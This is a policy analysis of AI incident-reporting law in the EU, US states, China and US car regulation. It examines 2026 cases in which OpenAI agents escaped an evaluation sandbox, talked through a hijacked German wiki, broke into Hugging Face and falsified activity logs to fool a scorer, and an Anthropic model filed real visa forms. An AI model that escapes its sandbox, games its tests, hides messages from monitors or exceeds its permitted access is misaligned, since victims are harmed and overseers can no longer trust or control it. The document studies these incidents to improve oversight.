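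Article 73 sets no deadline for a developer to complete an incomplete first report. The three states don't require a second report. A developer that learns more after filing "may" send an amended report, so a short description written three days after the event can legally be the only one it files. New York could require more information without new legislation, since Wiley notes that the state's office may write rules requiring it after a critical safety incident.

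### A worked example: stolen weights

When a company discovers an incident gradually, the rules on when deadlines start and the rules on staged reports apply together. Suppose a frontier developer sells its model in Europe and has signed the Code. On day 0, its security team sees an unusual data transfer and has good reason to suspect that someone has copied the model's weights. On day 3, an investigation confirms the theft. On day 9, the company learns that criminals used the stolen model in a cyberattack on a hospital.

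Assume also that the company files each report on the last permitted day and resolves both the theft and the attack on day 65.

| Report | Theft, if suspicion starts the clock (day 0) | Theft, if confirmation starts the clock (day 3) | Attack (day 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Code: initial report** | Day 5 | Day 8 | Day 14 |
| **Code: updates** | Days 33 and 61 | Days 36 and 64 | Day 42 |
| **Code: final report** | Day 125 | Day 125 | Day 125 |
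| **Illinois** | None | None | Day 12, if someone was hurt |
| **New York** | None | None | Day 12, if someone was hurt |
| **California** | None | None | Day 24, if someone was hurt |
| **State emergency rule** | None | None | Day 10, if someone was hurt and there is imminent danger |

The Code's reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the duty to report covers suspected breaches as well as proven ones. If the period started only on confirmation, a company that never confirmed its suspicion would have no deadline. It is therefore safer to count the reporting period for the theft from day 5.

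The attack could also trigger other deadlines under the Code. If it seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital's operation as critical infrastructure, the company would have to submit its initial report by day 11, an update by day 39 and, if the incident were still open, another by day 67. The company would have to report a patient's death by day 19 and serious harm to health by day 24, but its report on the cyberattack would already be due by day 14.

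Under the state laws, the developer would probably not have to report the attack unless it hurt someone. If it did, New York and Illinois would receive reports at least four days after the Code's deadline for a first report, even though their stated deadline is much shorter. California could receive its report 16 days after the Code's deadline.

If the model had instead copied its own weights to an outside server and hidden the transfer from its developer, the incident could fall under the state laws' deception category even if nobody was hurt. It would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Because the deadlines run from confirmation on day 3, reports would be due in New York and Illinois on day 6 and in California on day 18.

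Article 73 sets no deadline here because no high-risk AI system malfunctioned. A developer that hadn't signed the Code might owe no report under Article 55 until the attack on day 9. If the developer's business also came under NIS2, and the suspected theft counted as a significant incident, it would owe an early warning by day 1, a notification by day 3 and a final report a month later, around day 33. A European authority would then learn of the theft four days earlier than under the Code.

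### China's graded deadlines

Under China's national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, the reporting process depends on the incident's severity tier. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, put the measures into force on 1 November 2025. They apply to network operators in general, so an AI company must report a breach of its servers just as a bank would.

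The measures sort incidents into four tiers, and operators must report those in the upper three. An incident falls into the second-lowest tier if it leaks the personal data of at least 1 million people or causes direct financial losses of at least 5 million yuan. The thresholds are 10 million people or 20 million yuan for the next tier up, and 100 million people or 100 million yuan for the top tier.

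An ordinary operator must report an incident to the internet regulator's provincial office within four hours. An operator of critical infrastructure must report to the police and the agency that supervises it within one hour. For incidents in the top two tiers, the provincial office must then inform the national regulator within an hour, and the supervising agency must do so within half an hour.

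A chatbot company that leaks the chat histories of 2 million people has four hours to tell the provincial office. If the leak affects 12 million people, the national regulator must also be told within five hours, or within 90 minutes for critical infrastructure. The operator has 30 days after it finishes handling the incident to submit a full analysis.

China's rules limit the delay after a report arrives as well as before. The deadlines they set for officials are the most useful feature for other countries to copy. In New York, a developer can meet the 72-hour deadline and its report can still sit unread, because the law doesn't say how quickly the office must review it.

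Four hours is very little time to count the victims of a data leak, let alone find its cause, but the measures allow operators to send basic facts first and add the rest later. Operators must still pick a tier almost at once, using thresholds that depend on figures they may not have. This approach works better for outages, whose length is easy to measure, than for cases where a model may have deceived its developer.

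### How the United States revised its crash-reporting order

The longest-running American requirement for fast reports on AI systems applies to cars. In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, ordered more than 100 manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if an automated driving system or driver-assistance system had been on at any point in the previous 30 seconds. Automated driving systems drive without a human's constant attention, while driver-assistance systems steer and control speed under human supervision.

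NHTSA wanted to spot dangerous defects quickly. Before the order, it relied heavily on complaints, press coverage and companies' voluntary cooperation, so it could learn of a crash late or not at all.

The order's reporting deadline ran from when a company received notice of a crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if the company had not verified the facts. Notice comes much earlier than a "determination", so this rule leaves a company little room to delay its deadline by investigating.

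Donald Trump's transition team had recommended repealing the order, but NHTSA kept it and relaxed its deadlines and thresholds. The Department of Transportation announced the amendment in April 2025, and it took effect that June.

| | Original order, 2021 | Amended order, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious crashes** | Report within 1 day of notice; update within 10 days | One report within 5 days of notice |
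| **Driver-assistance crashes that count** | Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, a vehicle towed away, or involvement of a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | The same list, except that a tow-away alone no longer counts and the car must have struck the vulnerable road user |
| **Less serious crashes of automated vehicles** | Monthly report, however small the damage | Monthly report if property damage is likely to exceed $1,000 |

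Under the original order, a company that learned of a serious crash on a Monday had to report it by Tuesday and submit an update by Thursday of the following week. Under the amended order, it has to submit one report by Saturday.

The department said it wanted to focus on critical safety information and remove unnecessary and duplicative requirements. Some duplication came from the order's design, which required both a one-day report and a ten-day update for one serious crash. If the manufacturer and the operator were different companies, both had to report it.

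The volume of reports was substantial but manageable for a national regulator. NHTSA's first data release, in June 2022, covered 392 crashes involving driver assistance and 130 involving automated driving over about ten months, or roughly 50 a month. No one was injured in 108 of the 130 automated-driving crashes. Reuters reported in December 2024 that the agency had analysed more than 2,700 crashes and the data had contributed to ten investigations and nine recalls.

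Tesla accounted for 273 of the first 392 reported driver-assistance crashes, but we can't tell from these totals which company was safest. Tesla had many such cars on the road, and it learned through their data connections of crashes that other manufacturers might never have learned of. Even when a reporting deadline runs from the time a company learns of an incident, reporting still depends on how well the company monitors its products.

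Under the amendment, NHTSA may learn of the most serious crashes up to four days later, but it receives fewer, better-informed reports. That is reasonable if the data is mainly used to find patterns over months. It is harder to defend when a fault has just killed someone and thousands of other cars are running the same software version. NHTSA could have kept a very brief one-day notice for deaths and dropped only the duplicate paperwork.

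A follow-up report can still be inaccurate. After a 2023 crash, the robotaxi company Cruise filed a one-day report and a ten-day update, and both omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

### Speed against accuracy

A fast report can give officials time to prevent further harm, but companies usually know least at the start. They may name the wrong cause, underestimate the number of victims or report an event that turns out to be harmless. Engineers may also have to explain a failure to lawyers while they should be stopping it.

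In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena proposed matching the deadline to the urgency of the event. They would require rapid reports only for a small group of the most severe incidents that need a response from the police or other agencies. Many other events, including breaches like the one at Hugging Face, could have longer deadlines so that companies could focus on repairs. If a quick report would interfere with repairs, the law could require only a simple notice at first, and a full report once the company had resolved the incident or officials asked for it.

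The proposal for a simple notice is convincing because the notice, like the states' existing reports, takes little work. A company that can't write one within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred probably also has trouble with internal communication.

Early notices create false alarms. Suppose developers suspect 100 thefts of model weights over several years, and 20 turn out to be real, each taking three days to confirm. If developers report as soon as they suspect a theft, the authority receives 80 false notices, which take two weeks of one employee's time at an hour each. But it also gets three extra days to respond to each real theft, which could be enough to warn other companies targeted by the same thieves. Early notice is harder to justify for minor events, where there could be thousands of false alarms and three extra days would rarely matter.

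The argument for longer deadlines is weaker for events like the Hugging Face breach. Arnold and Llerena themselves note that OpenAI's agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software vulnerability. Until someone fixes such a flaw, other organisations that use the software are exposed to it, however little damage the original incident did. A deadline based only on the harm so far would give the developer longer to report this kind of event. Legislators could require a notice within 72 hours whenever the same fault could still affect others, and keep the longer deadline for events that the developer has fully contained.

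A short first notice should be followed by a compulsory full report, which the states don't yet require. If the full report were due on a fixed date, such as 30 days after the notice, engineers could deal with the emergency first. A company that still couldn't explain the incident by then could file what it knew and state when it expected to finish.

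## How the rules applied to the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models left their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. California's reporting law had been in force for six months, and state officials later said it did not require OpenAI to report the breach. OpenAI nevertheless told the public and the EU's AI Office. Two smaller cases from the same year, involving a German wiki and a US visa website, took longer to become public.

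### The Hugging Face breach

The evaluation measured how well several models could attack software. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, and it meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Over the weekend of 11 and 12 July, hundreds of the agents worked together to attack Hugging Face. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and took login credentials and a limited amount of private data.

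Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. When Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent system was responsible but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI connected the breach to its models four days later. Its later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), shows that it had seen warning signs well before then.

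| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| **Late May** | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| **5 July** | OpenAI opens a security investigation after agents cause an outage. It makes repairs and then resumes the evaluations |
| **10–13 July** | Agents break into Hugging Face, which eventually cuts them off |
| **16 July** | Hugging Face announces the breach |
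| **19 July** | A security alert leads OpenAI to discover what the agents have been doing on its own network |
| **20 July** | OpenAI links the agents to the Hugging Face breach |
| **21 July** | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public |
| **28 July** | OpenAI adds that the agents also used accounts on four other online services |
| **26 August** | OpenAI and outside investigators publish detailed reports |

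The staff who handled the July outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating, although another team had seen signs of it in May. OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals.

OpenAI also had monitors that read the models' chain of thought, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring methods using what it learned from the incident.

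The outside investigators were two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

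In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions to their test. METR concluded that they were mainly looking for clues about how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. The difference between the two explanations matters legally because one category in the state laws depends on whether a model deceived its developer.

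### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The San Francisco news site Mission Local quotes a spokesperson for the office as saying the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

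The breach clearly falls outside three of the law's four categories. It injured nobody, so it could not qualify as a theft of weights or a loss of control, and the damage was far too small to qualify as a catastrophe. If the agents had behaved the same way and OpenAI had made the same mistakes, but the target had been a hospital's software supplier and the disruption had injured one patient, OpenAI would probably have had to report a loss of control.

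The only remaining category is deception. In July, when OpenAI had published only a summary, Arnold and Llerena found it unclear whether the breach met all of that category's conditions. METR's report has since filled in some of the missing facts.

The first condition is that the model used deceptive techniques. In July, outsiders could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR found that some agents had developed a way to make their activity records show one command while they ran another. At least 96 of about 1,300 records, or 7%, contained such false entries. The entries METR found were small tests of the method, but they were deceptive in any ordinary sense.

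The deception must also be directed against the developer and serve to subvert its controls or monitoring. In the cases METR saw, the agents' written reasoning about altering records was always about fooling the automated scorer, never people. The agents expected the scorer to check whether they had broken the rules, which is close to monitoring, though OpenAI could argue that a scorer only marks a test. OpenAI had not set up a check for rule-breaking, but the law's wording seems to cover attempts to subvert monitoring as well as successful subversion. At least one agent also wrote a harmless-looking description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, but that would not count because it was aimed at Hugging Face.

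METR's evidence on deception is incomplete. The investigators had more records than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse them. They warn that its summaries may understate deceptive behaviour and that the investigation could have missed subtler false entries.

The law also excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED reported that this exclusion covers the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, which fits the text better because OpenAI apparently did not design the test to find out whether agents would falsify records.

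The final condition is that the model's behaviour "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to meet. The breach caused limited financial harm, far short of mass deaths or $1 billion in damage. They add that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences of its actions, so a loose reading could make almost any capable model's misbehaviour reportable.

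A reasonable argument on the other side is that the agents engaged in two kinds of dangerous conduct listed in the law's definition of catastrophic risk: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evasion of their developer's control. If "demonstrates" means that the breach revealed a greater risk than people had thought, the breach didn't have to make a catastrophe more likely. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that today's models already make loss-of-control incidents possible. However, OpenAI's statement doesn't settle the question, because a loss of control can do far less damage than the definition requires.

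The timing made a report even less likely. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, California's 15-day deadline expired on 4 August. METR published its evidence of false records on 26 August, more than two weeks after Snow gave the state's view. OpenAI had the records and could have searched them sooner, but a company that has to report only once it has found deception has little reason to search them quickly.

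California could also have learned of the breach from the summaries of risk from internal use that large developers file confidentially with the state, as described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. But a summary can arrive months after an event, and the law does not require it to describe individual incidents. The state can also investigate without a report, and Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the breach.

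The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force. They use the same definition, so the same doubts would have arisen under them, and the deadline would have been shorter. Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach.

### Why the EU could reach a different answer

OpenAI also disclosed the breach to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI's decision to notify the office doesn't show that it had to, since a company can report an event when it is unsure of its duty. According to act legal, the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

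The case that OpenAI had a duty to report is strongest under the Code of Practice, which it has signed. The Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt, and an attack on dozens of another company's servers fits that description well. If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, its first report was due by 25 July.

The case for reporting is weaker under the Act's own definition. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and any property damage was probably too small to count as serious. The loss of private data could infringe people's right to data protection if the data included personal information, but the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems would count only large-scale infringements. A developer that had not signed the Code would therefore have a better argument for not reporting.

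Which models were involved could also matter, because the Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to companies that place them on the EU market. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, but the research model that did most of the damage was not. If Sol had not taken part, OpenAI could have argued that the incident involved no model covered by Article 55. The AI Office might have replied that the research model contributed to products the company planned to sell. METR did not investigate whether it did, because the question was outside the agreed scope.

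OpenAI's duty to report would also have been doubtful if it had stopped the agents before they reached another company. That was roughly the situation in late May, when staff saw that agents had reached the internet without permission. If that had counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, a report would have been due around the start of June, more than five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

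An earlier reporting duty might still have failed, because the team that saw the problem in May did not get its significance across to the people who later handled the outage and might not have reached the staff responsible for legal reports either. A law that starts the deadline when "the developer" becomes aware also leaves room to dispute whose knowledge counts. Regulators could treat the knowledge of any employee responsible for running or monitoring the model as the company's own, which would give companies a reason to improve their internal reporting.

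### The wiki that agents used as a message board

On 4 September, Reuters revealed in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) that OpenAI agents had turned a German website into a bulletin board for other agents. It based the story on new outside research and two people familiar with the matter. The site was DseWiki, a programming wiki. According to Stanciuc's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (2026), researchers found more than 15,000 edits that the agents had made in May and June.

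*OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not disclosed the incident and responded publicly only after the Reuters story. It is less clear how long the company had known. Stanciuc writes that the edits went undetected until late August, which would mean that poor monitoring caused most of the delay. But *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks, so at least part of the delay was the company's choice.

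OpenAI had already described this kind of behaviour in general terms on 26 August, when it said that agents in training had left notes in outside systems, which other agents found and used to communicate. It did not mention the wiki. In July, the company had said that it had found no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face breach. Both statements could be accurate and still leave the public unaware that agents had made thousands of edits to somebody else's website.

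No law clearly required OpenAI to report the wiki incident. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover it, which is unsurprising because nobody was hurt. The law's deception category might apply if the agents used the wiki to hide their communication from OpenAI and this demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe.

The EU rules are not much clearer, even though the website was German. If anyone could edit the wiki, the agents may not have broken through any security, and their edits would be hard to call a serious cybersecurity breach. Cleaning up 15,000 edits could be a lot of work for a small site's volunteers, but it probably isn't serious harm to property under the Act.

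### The visa applications

The Anthropic case caused even less damage. The company's model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them when the problem came to light, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

This case is often treated as an example of a company reporting its own mistake. Hoefer's account supports that view, and *Anthropic, 20 richieste di visto inviate dall'IA* (Cammarota, 2026) also reports that Anthropic informed the authorities. However, *Anthropic, sistemi IA hanno compiuto azioni "non intenzionali" su siti governativi* (Pace, 2026) cites the Washington Post and reports that the incidents emerged after the State Department had made the applications known. Both could be true if Anthropic told the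 department privately and the department then told others. If the department noticed the forms first, the case is weaker evidence for voluntary disclosure.

In an internal review, Anthropic found further problems in tests and in its employees' use of the models. In one case, an agent exploited a flaw in a state government website to view public records for free. The review also uncovered the false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. The police system had marked the tip as spam, but the police still called the delay in notifying them "unacceptable", according to Izvestia Ukraine's *Під час випробувань ШІ Claude Haiku самовільно подав 20 фейкових заявок* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

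The visa applications almost certainly fell outside the reporting laws. They injured nobody, and if they deceived anyone, it was the State Department, not Anthropic. Twenty unprocessed forms also don't amount to any of the harms in the EU definition. Even if the harm had been serious, the state laws might not have applied, because the model involved may not count as a frontier model. Izvestia Ukraine identifies it as Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

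After the incidents, Anthropic cut off its agents' web access during tests and revised its evaluation process. Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that the White House told AI companies that disclosing unauthorised agent behaviour was "not optional".

### Comparing the three cases

| | Hugging Face | German wiki | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
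| **Harm** | Intruders on dozens of servers; stolen credentials and some private data; no injuries | More than 15,000 unwanted edits | 20 false applications, none processed |
| **Who found it** | Hugging Face found the intrusion; OpenAI identified its models as the cause | Outside researchers | Accounts differ on whether Anthropic or the State Department came first |
| **Time from event to public disclosure** | About 10 days; one day after OpenAI made the link | Three to four months after the first edits | Four to five months for the first application; about six to ten weeks for the rest |
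| **Did California require a report?** | No, according to state officials | No, according to Mission Local | Almost certainly not |
| **Did the EU require a report?** | Yes, according to Bastians and Herbosch | Unclear, probably not | Probably not |

The amount of harm in each case did not reliably indicate how much officials could learn from it. The Hugging Face breach showed that agents could coordinate an attack on a real company, and the damage was limited partly because of what the agents happened to be looking for. A rule requiring a report whenever an agent enters another organisation's systems without permission would have covered this breach.

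That rule might not have covered the wiki and the visa forms, where the agents may have used pages open to anyone. A duty to report every action outside an agent's permitted limits would cover all three, but also many trivial events. For cases like the visa forms, a short entry in a regular summary would probably be enough.

All three cases appear to have arisen while the companies were training or testing models, so a duty that began only when customers used the models would not have covered them. Testing can also be more dangerous than ordinary use. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise computer systems during the same evaluation more than 100-fold. A regulator that examined only the public product would have seen a much safer system than the one that attacked Hugging Face.

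Voluntary disclosure worked best when a victim had already gone public. OpenAI acted quickly once it had linked its agents to the incident at Hugging Face, and its later reports contain far more detail than California's law would have required. But the company also decided what outsiders could examine. METR agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the incident, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators.

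We can't use these three cases to estimate how often such incidents happen, because we know only about incidents that somebody found and disclosed. In response to the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found that its models had compromised systems at three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). This gives a slightly better estimate of about one run in 47,000, if each incident came from a single run.

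That figure covers only one company's cybersecurity tests, and a search of those tests was unlikely to find a mistake on a visa website. Anthropic announced the results on 30 July, more than two months after its model had filed the first visa application, but the visa case did not become public until October.

The cases also can't show whether a legal duty would have led to faster reports. OpenAI might have notified California within days if the law had clearly covered the Hugging Face breach. A deadline that began only when the company discovered the wiki edits might have changed very little.

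## What a report contains and how incidents are investigated

A company can satisfy California's reporting duty with three or four sentences. The European Commission's form for general-purpose models requires much more, including the incident's cause once the company has found it. In both places the developer usually writes the only account of what happened, so officials who doubt that account need evidence and someone able to examine it.

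### Comparing the forms

A California report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use. The company doesn't have to name the model, explain the cause or describe what it did afterwards. Singer and colleagues write that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

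The Commission published its template for general-purpose models in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). Its fields follow nine items in the Code's safety chapter, which *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) reproduces. Seven of these items belong in the initial report, while the root cause and any related patterns can come later.

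Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, present the OECD's attempt to define reporting fields that every country could share. They collected 88 possible criteria from four sources, including a public incident database and a portal for product recalls, and kept 29. Only seven are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date is optional. Having few compulsory fields suits a form open to anyone, since a victim may not know which system caused the harm. Developers do have that information, and the framework lets authorities make more fields compulsory.

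In the earlier warehouse accident, an agent ignored a stop command and a robot broke a worker's arm. Suppose the developer had released a new version of the model a month before the accident, and agents in other warehouses had since ignored 11 stop commands without hurting anyone. Suppose also that the injury is serious enough for the Code to apply, and that the developer answers every compulsory question truthfully but adds nothing.

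| Fact about the accident | California | Commission's template | OECD, compulsory fields only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Date** | Yes | Yes, start and end | No |
| **What happened** | Short statement | Chain of events | Description |
| **The injury** | Yes, as the reason the event qualifies | Yes, with the victim | Type of harm and severity |
| **Model version** | No | Yes | No |
| **Evidence** | No | Description of what exists | Supporting material |
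| **Company's response** | No | Yes, with any advice to officials | No |
| **Why the agent ignored the command** | No | By the final report | A broad category, such as "contributing factor" |
| **The 11 near misses** | No | By the final report, if monitoring found them | No |
| **Internal use** | Yes (here, none) | No separate field | No |

California's officials would learn that a robot had injured a worker, but not that the same model was ignoring commands elsewhere. The AI Office would know the model version from the initial report and could ask who else was using it. The Code's last item also gives the EU some information about near misses, which a developer doesn't have to report separately. But the Code only requires signatories to answer to the best of their knowledge, and they can record an item as missing if they don't have it.

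The Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), records separately when the incident happened, when the company detected it and when the company became aware that it was reportable. This is especially useful because an authority could see, for example, that a company took three weeks after detecting an incident to realise it was reportable. The form is weaker on technical detail. It has fields for a batch number and a firmware version, which suit a medical scanner, but none for prompts or permissions.

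The draft form also states that submitting it is not a conclusion that the AI system failed or caused the harm. California's list has no such disclaimer. It requires the company to explain why the event meets the legal definition, and a cautious lawyer will probably keep that explanation short.

Dixon and Frase (2025) argue in *AI Incidents* that the contents of mandatory reports should also guide voluntary reports and reports from the public. For example, if a warehouse worker and the developer both named the model version, officials could tell that their reports described the same fault.

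### The evidence behind a report

To check a developer's explanation, an investigator needs several kinds of record:

- **Logs:** These show the order of events as well as the outcome.
- **Model version:** A later version may not repeat the fault.
- **Prompts:** These include the developer's standing instructions. A line telling the warehouse agent never to miss a delivery deadline could explain the accident.
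- **System settings:** These show, for example, which safety filters were on.
- **Tool permissions:** They reveal whether the agent used access that someone had given it or found a way around a restriction.
- **Staff decisions:** A log can show that a system restarted after a warning, but not who approved the restart or what they knew.

Investigators often need to rerun the system as well. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different behaviour each time. Suppose the warehouse agent ignores one stop command in 200. An investigator who repeats the situation 100 times has a 39% chance of seeing the fault, and would need about 600 runs for a 95% chance. If the company has deleted the old model or lost its settings, the reruns may be useless because they would test a different system.

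Much of this evidence disappears early. According to act legal, the Commission reasons that companies may have lost or overwritten signs of a coming incident by the time they notice it, so they need to track relevant information beforehand. Signatories of the Code must keep the relevant information they gather for at least five years, but this doesn't clearly protect raw logs that a company deleted before it recognised the incident. Anthropic took about two months to notice its model's false police tip, and a company that deleted test logs after 30 days would no longer have had the logs to examine.

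GovAI recommends that governments specify which data frontier developers must preserve. One workable rule would be to keep all logs from agent tests for at least six months, and to stop deleting anything relevant as soon as an employee suspects an incident. Test logs usually contain little customer data, so keeping them raises fewer privacy problems than keeping all users' chatbot conversations. An investigator should also request complaints and bug reports. Many companies collect these without calling them incidents, according to an article from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures.

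Investigators also need logs they can trust. According to Hoefer, the federal guidance of October 2026 calls for tamper-resistant logs and a reconstruction of what the agents did. One common technique adds to each log entry a code calculated from the previous entry, so the codes no longer match if someone later changes an entry. This technique would not have exposed the false records in the Hugging Face case, because the agents made the log show the wrong command from the start. To catch that, a company needs a second record, such as a network gateway's log.

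Developers don't yet have a detailed federal standard for what to include in an incident report or how to investigate an incident. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a meeting of more than 400 specialists, still lists evidence collection as future work.

### Tracing an agent to its developer

When an agent attacks another organisation, the evidence is split between the victim and the developer. Combining it requires the more reliable tracing that GovAI recommends.

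Developers could sign their agents' internet traffic by having a gateway attach a cryptographic signature and a run number to each request an agent sends. The victim of an incident would look up the signature in a public register, contact the developer and give it the run number, so the developer could find the right logs. The number would mean nothing to anyone else, so it would not reveal the user's identity.

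However, an agent that escapes by an unmonitored route won't carry a signature, and neither will a stolen or downloaded model. Governments could also let victims start a search. A victim would give a public authority the times of the attack and the network addresses involved, and the authority would require every frontier developer to search its logs for matches. This works without the agent's cooperation, but only if developers have recorded their agents' connections. It still fails when a criminal runs an open-weight model on a private server.

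### Who investigates

In most cases the developer investigates its own incidents. Its engineers know the system and can start the same day. But they may prefer an explanation that requires only a small repair over one that would delay a product or put a senior manager at fault.

A regulator can use legal powers to obtain records, but engineers may say little to officials who could later fine their employer. An outside evaluator may have more technical skill than the regulator, but a developer that invites one can limit what it examines, as OpenAI did with METR. GovAI writes that the limited scope of the voluntary investigations of 2026 left important questions unanswered, and that the EU does not require an independent outside investigation. A government could keep the evaluators' expertise and remove much of the conflict of interest by choosing the evaluator, setting the scope, and making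 the developer pay.

The United States investigates transport accidents more independently, through the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that covers plane crashes and major accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. After a serious plane crash, the board sends specialists to the site, each responsible for a subject such as the engines or the weather. It can demand documents and testimony, and it analyses the flight recorders. It also invites organisations with relevant knowledge, such as the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, to take part. They help establish the facts, but they can't send lawyers and don't write the board's analysis. The board's members then vote on the probable cause and issue safety recommendations. A full investigation often takes one to two years, though the board can make urgent recommendations sooner.

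Regulators such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), not the NTSB, have the power to fine an airline for causing a crash or to change a safety rule. Congress separated the board completely from the Department of Transportation in a 1974 law, partly because an investigation may find fault with the regulator. In 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the NTSB urged the FAA to re-examine the assumptions it accepted about how pilots respond to several alarms at once, a recommendation that an investigator employed by the FAA would have found harder to write.

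The separation also makes it easier for witnesses to speak openly. Federal law prevents people who sue for damages from using the board's reports as evidence, though they can still use the underlying facts. The board does not offer immunity, and the FBI takes the lead if the evidence points to a deliberate crime.

### An investigation board for AI

CSET proposes an independent agency that would find the root causes of incidents and publish evidence-based recommendations, to help developers improve their designs and legislators write better rules. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports that experts called for a new federal investigative agency after that year's AI breakouts. GovAI recommends independent investigations, which either a permanent board or outside appointees could carry out.

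A board's main advantage would be the power to decide what to examine. In the Hugging Face case, it could have asked why OpenAI resumed its evaluations after the outage in early July and who knew about the earlier warnings. It could also compare incidents at different companies, which no developer can do alone.

A national government or an industry levy could pay for an investigation board. Suppose the board employs 20 investigators at $300,000 a year each, including overheads, and assigns a team of five to each case for six months. It would finish eight cases a year and spend $6 million, or $750,000 per case. Because it could investigate only eight incidents a year, it would need a severity scheme to choose them.

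Expertise is a bigger problem, because many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that a board would investigate. Kolt and colleagues argue that a government body receiving sensitive AI information needs secure systems, technical competence, independence, and the resources and legal authority to act. They expect governments to need considerable time and talent to build all of this.

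The NTSB borrows engineers from the companies involved in a crash, but this may work less well for AI. After a plane crash, the manufacturer and the airline each have a reason to point out the other's failings, such as a design fault or poor maintenance. In an AI incident, one company may have built the model, run the test and kept the logs, so no participant would have a reason to contradict it. A board could invite engineers from rival developers, but the company under investigation would object to showing them its secrets.

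Investigators could protect some secrets by working at the developer's offices and leaving the model weights there. They would still have to take away notes on security flaws and training methods, which foreign intelligence services would like to steal. A small board that hires specialists for each case and keeps as little sensitive material as possible looks more realistic than an agency modeled fully on the NTSB.

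### Who gets to read the findings

California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, along with large developers' summaries of internal-use risks and reports from employee whistleblowers. Officials may send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, federal agencies or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. From 2027, the state must produce an annual summary of incident reports without company names. If it receives only two or three reports in a year, the summary will have to be vague, because a single detail, such as the involvement of a warehouse robot, could identify the developer.

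Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests, and to request only the data they strictly need. These rules don't prevent authorities from warning one another or the public about a danger. The Code requires signatories to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, but it has no such requirement for incident reports.

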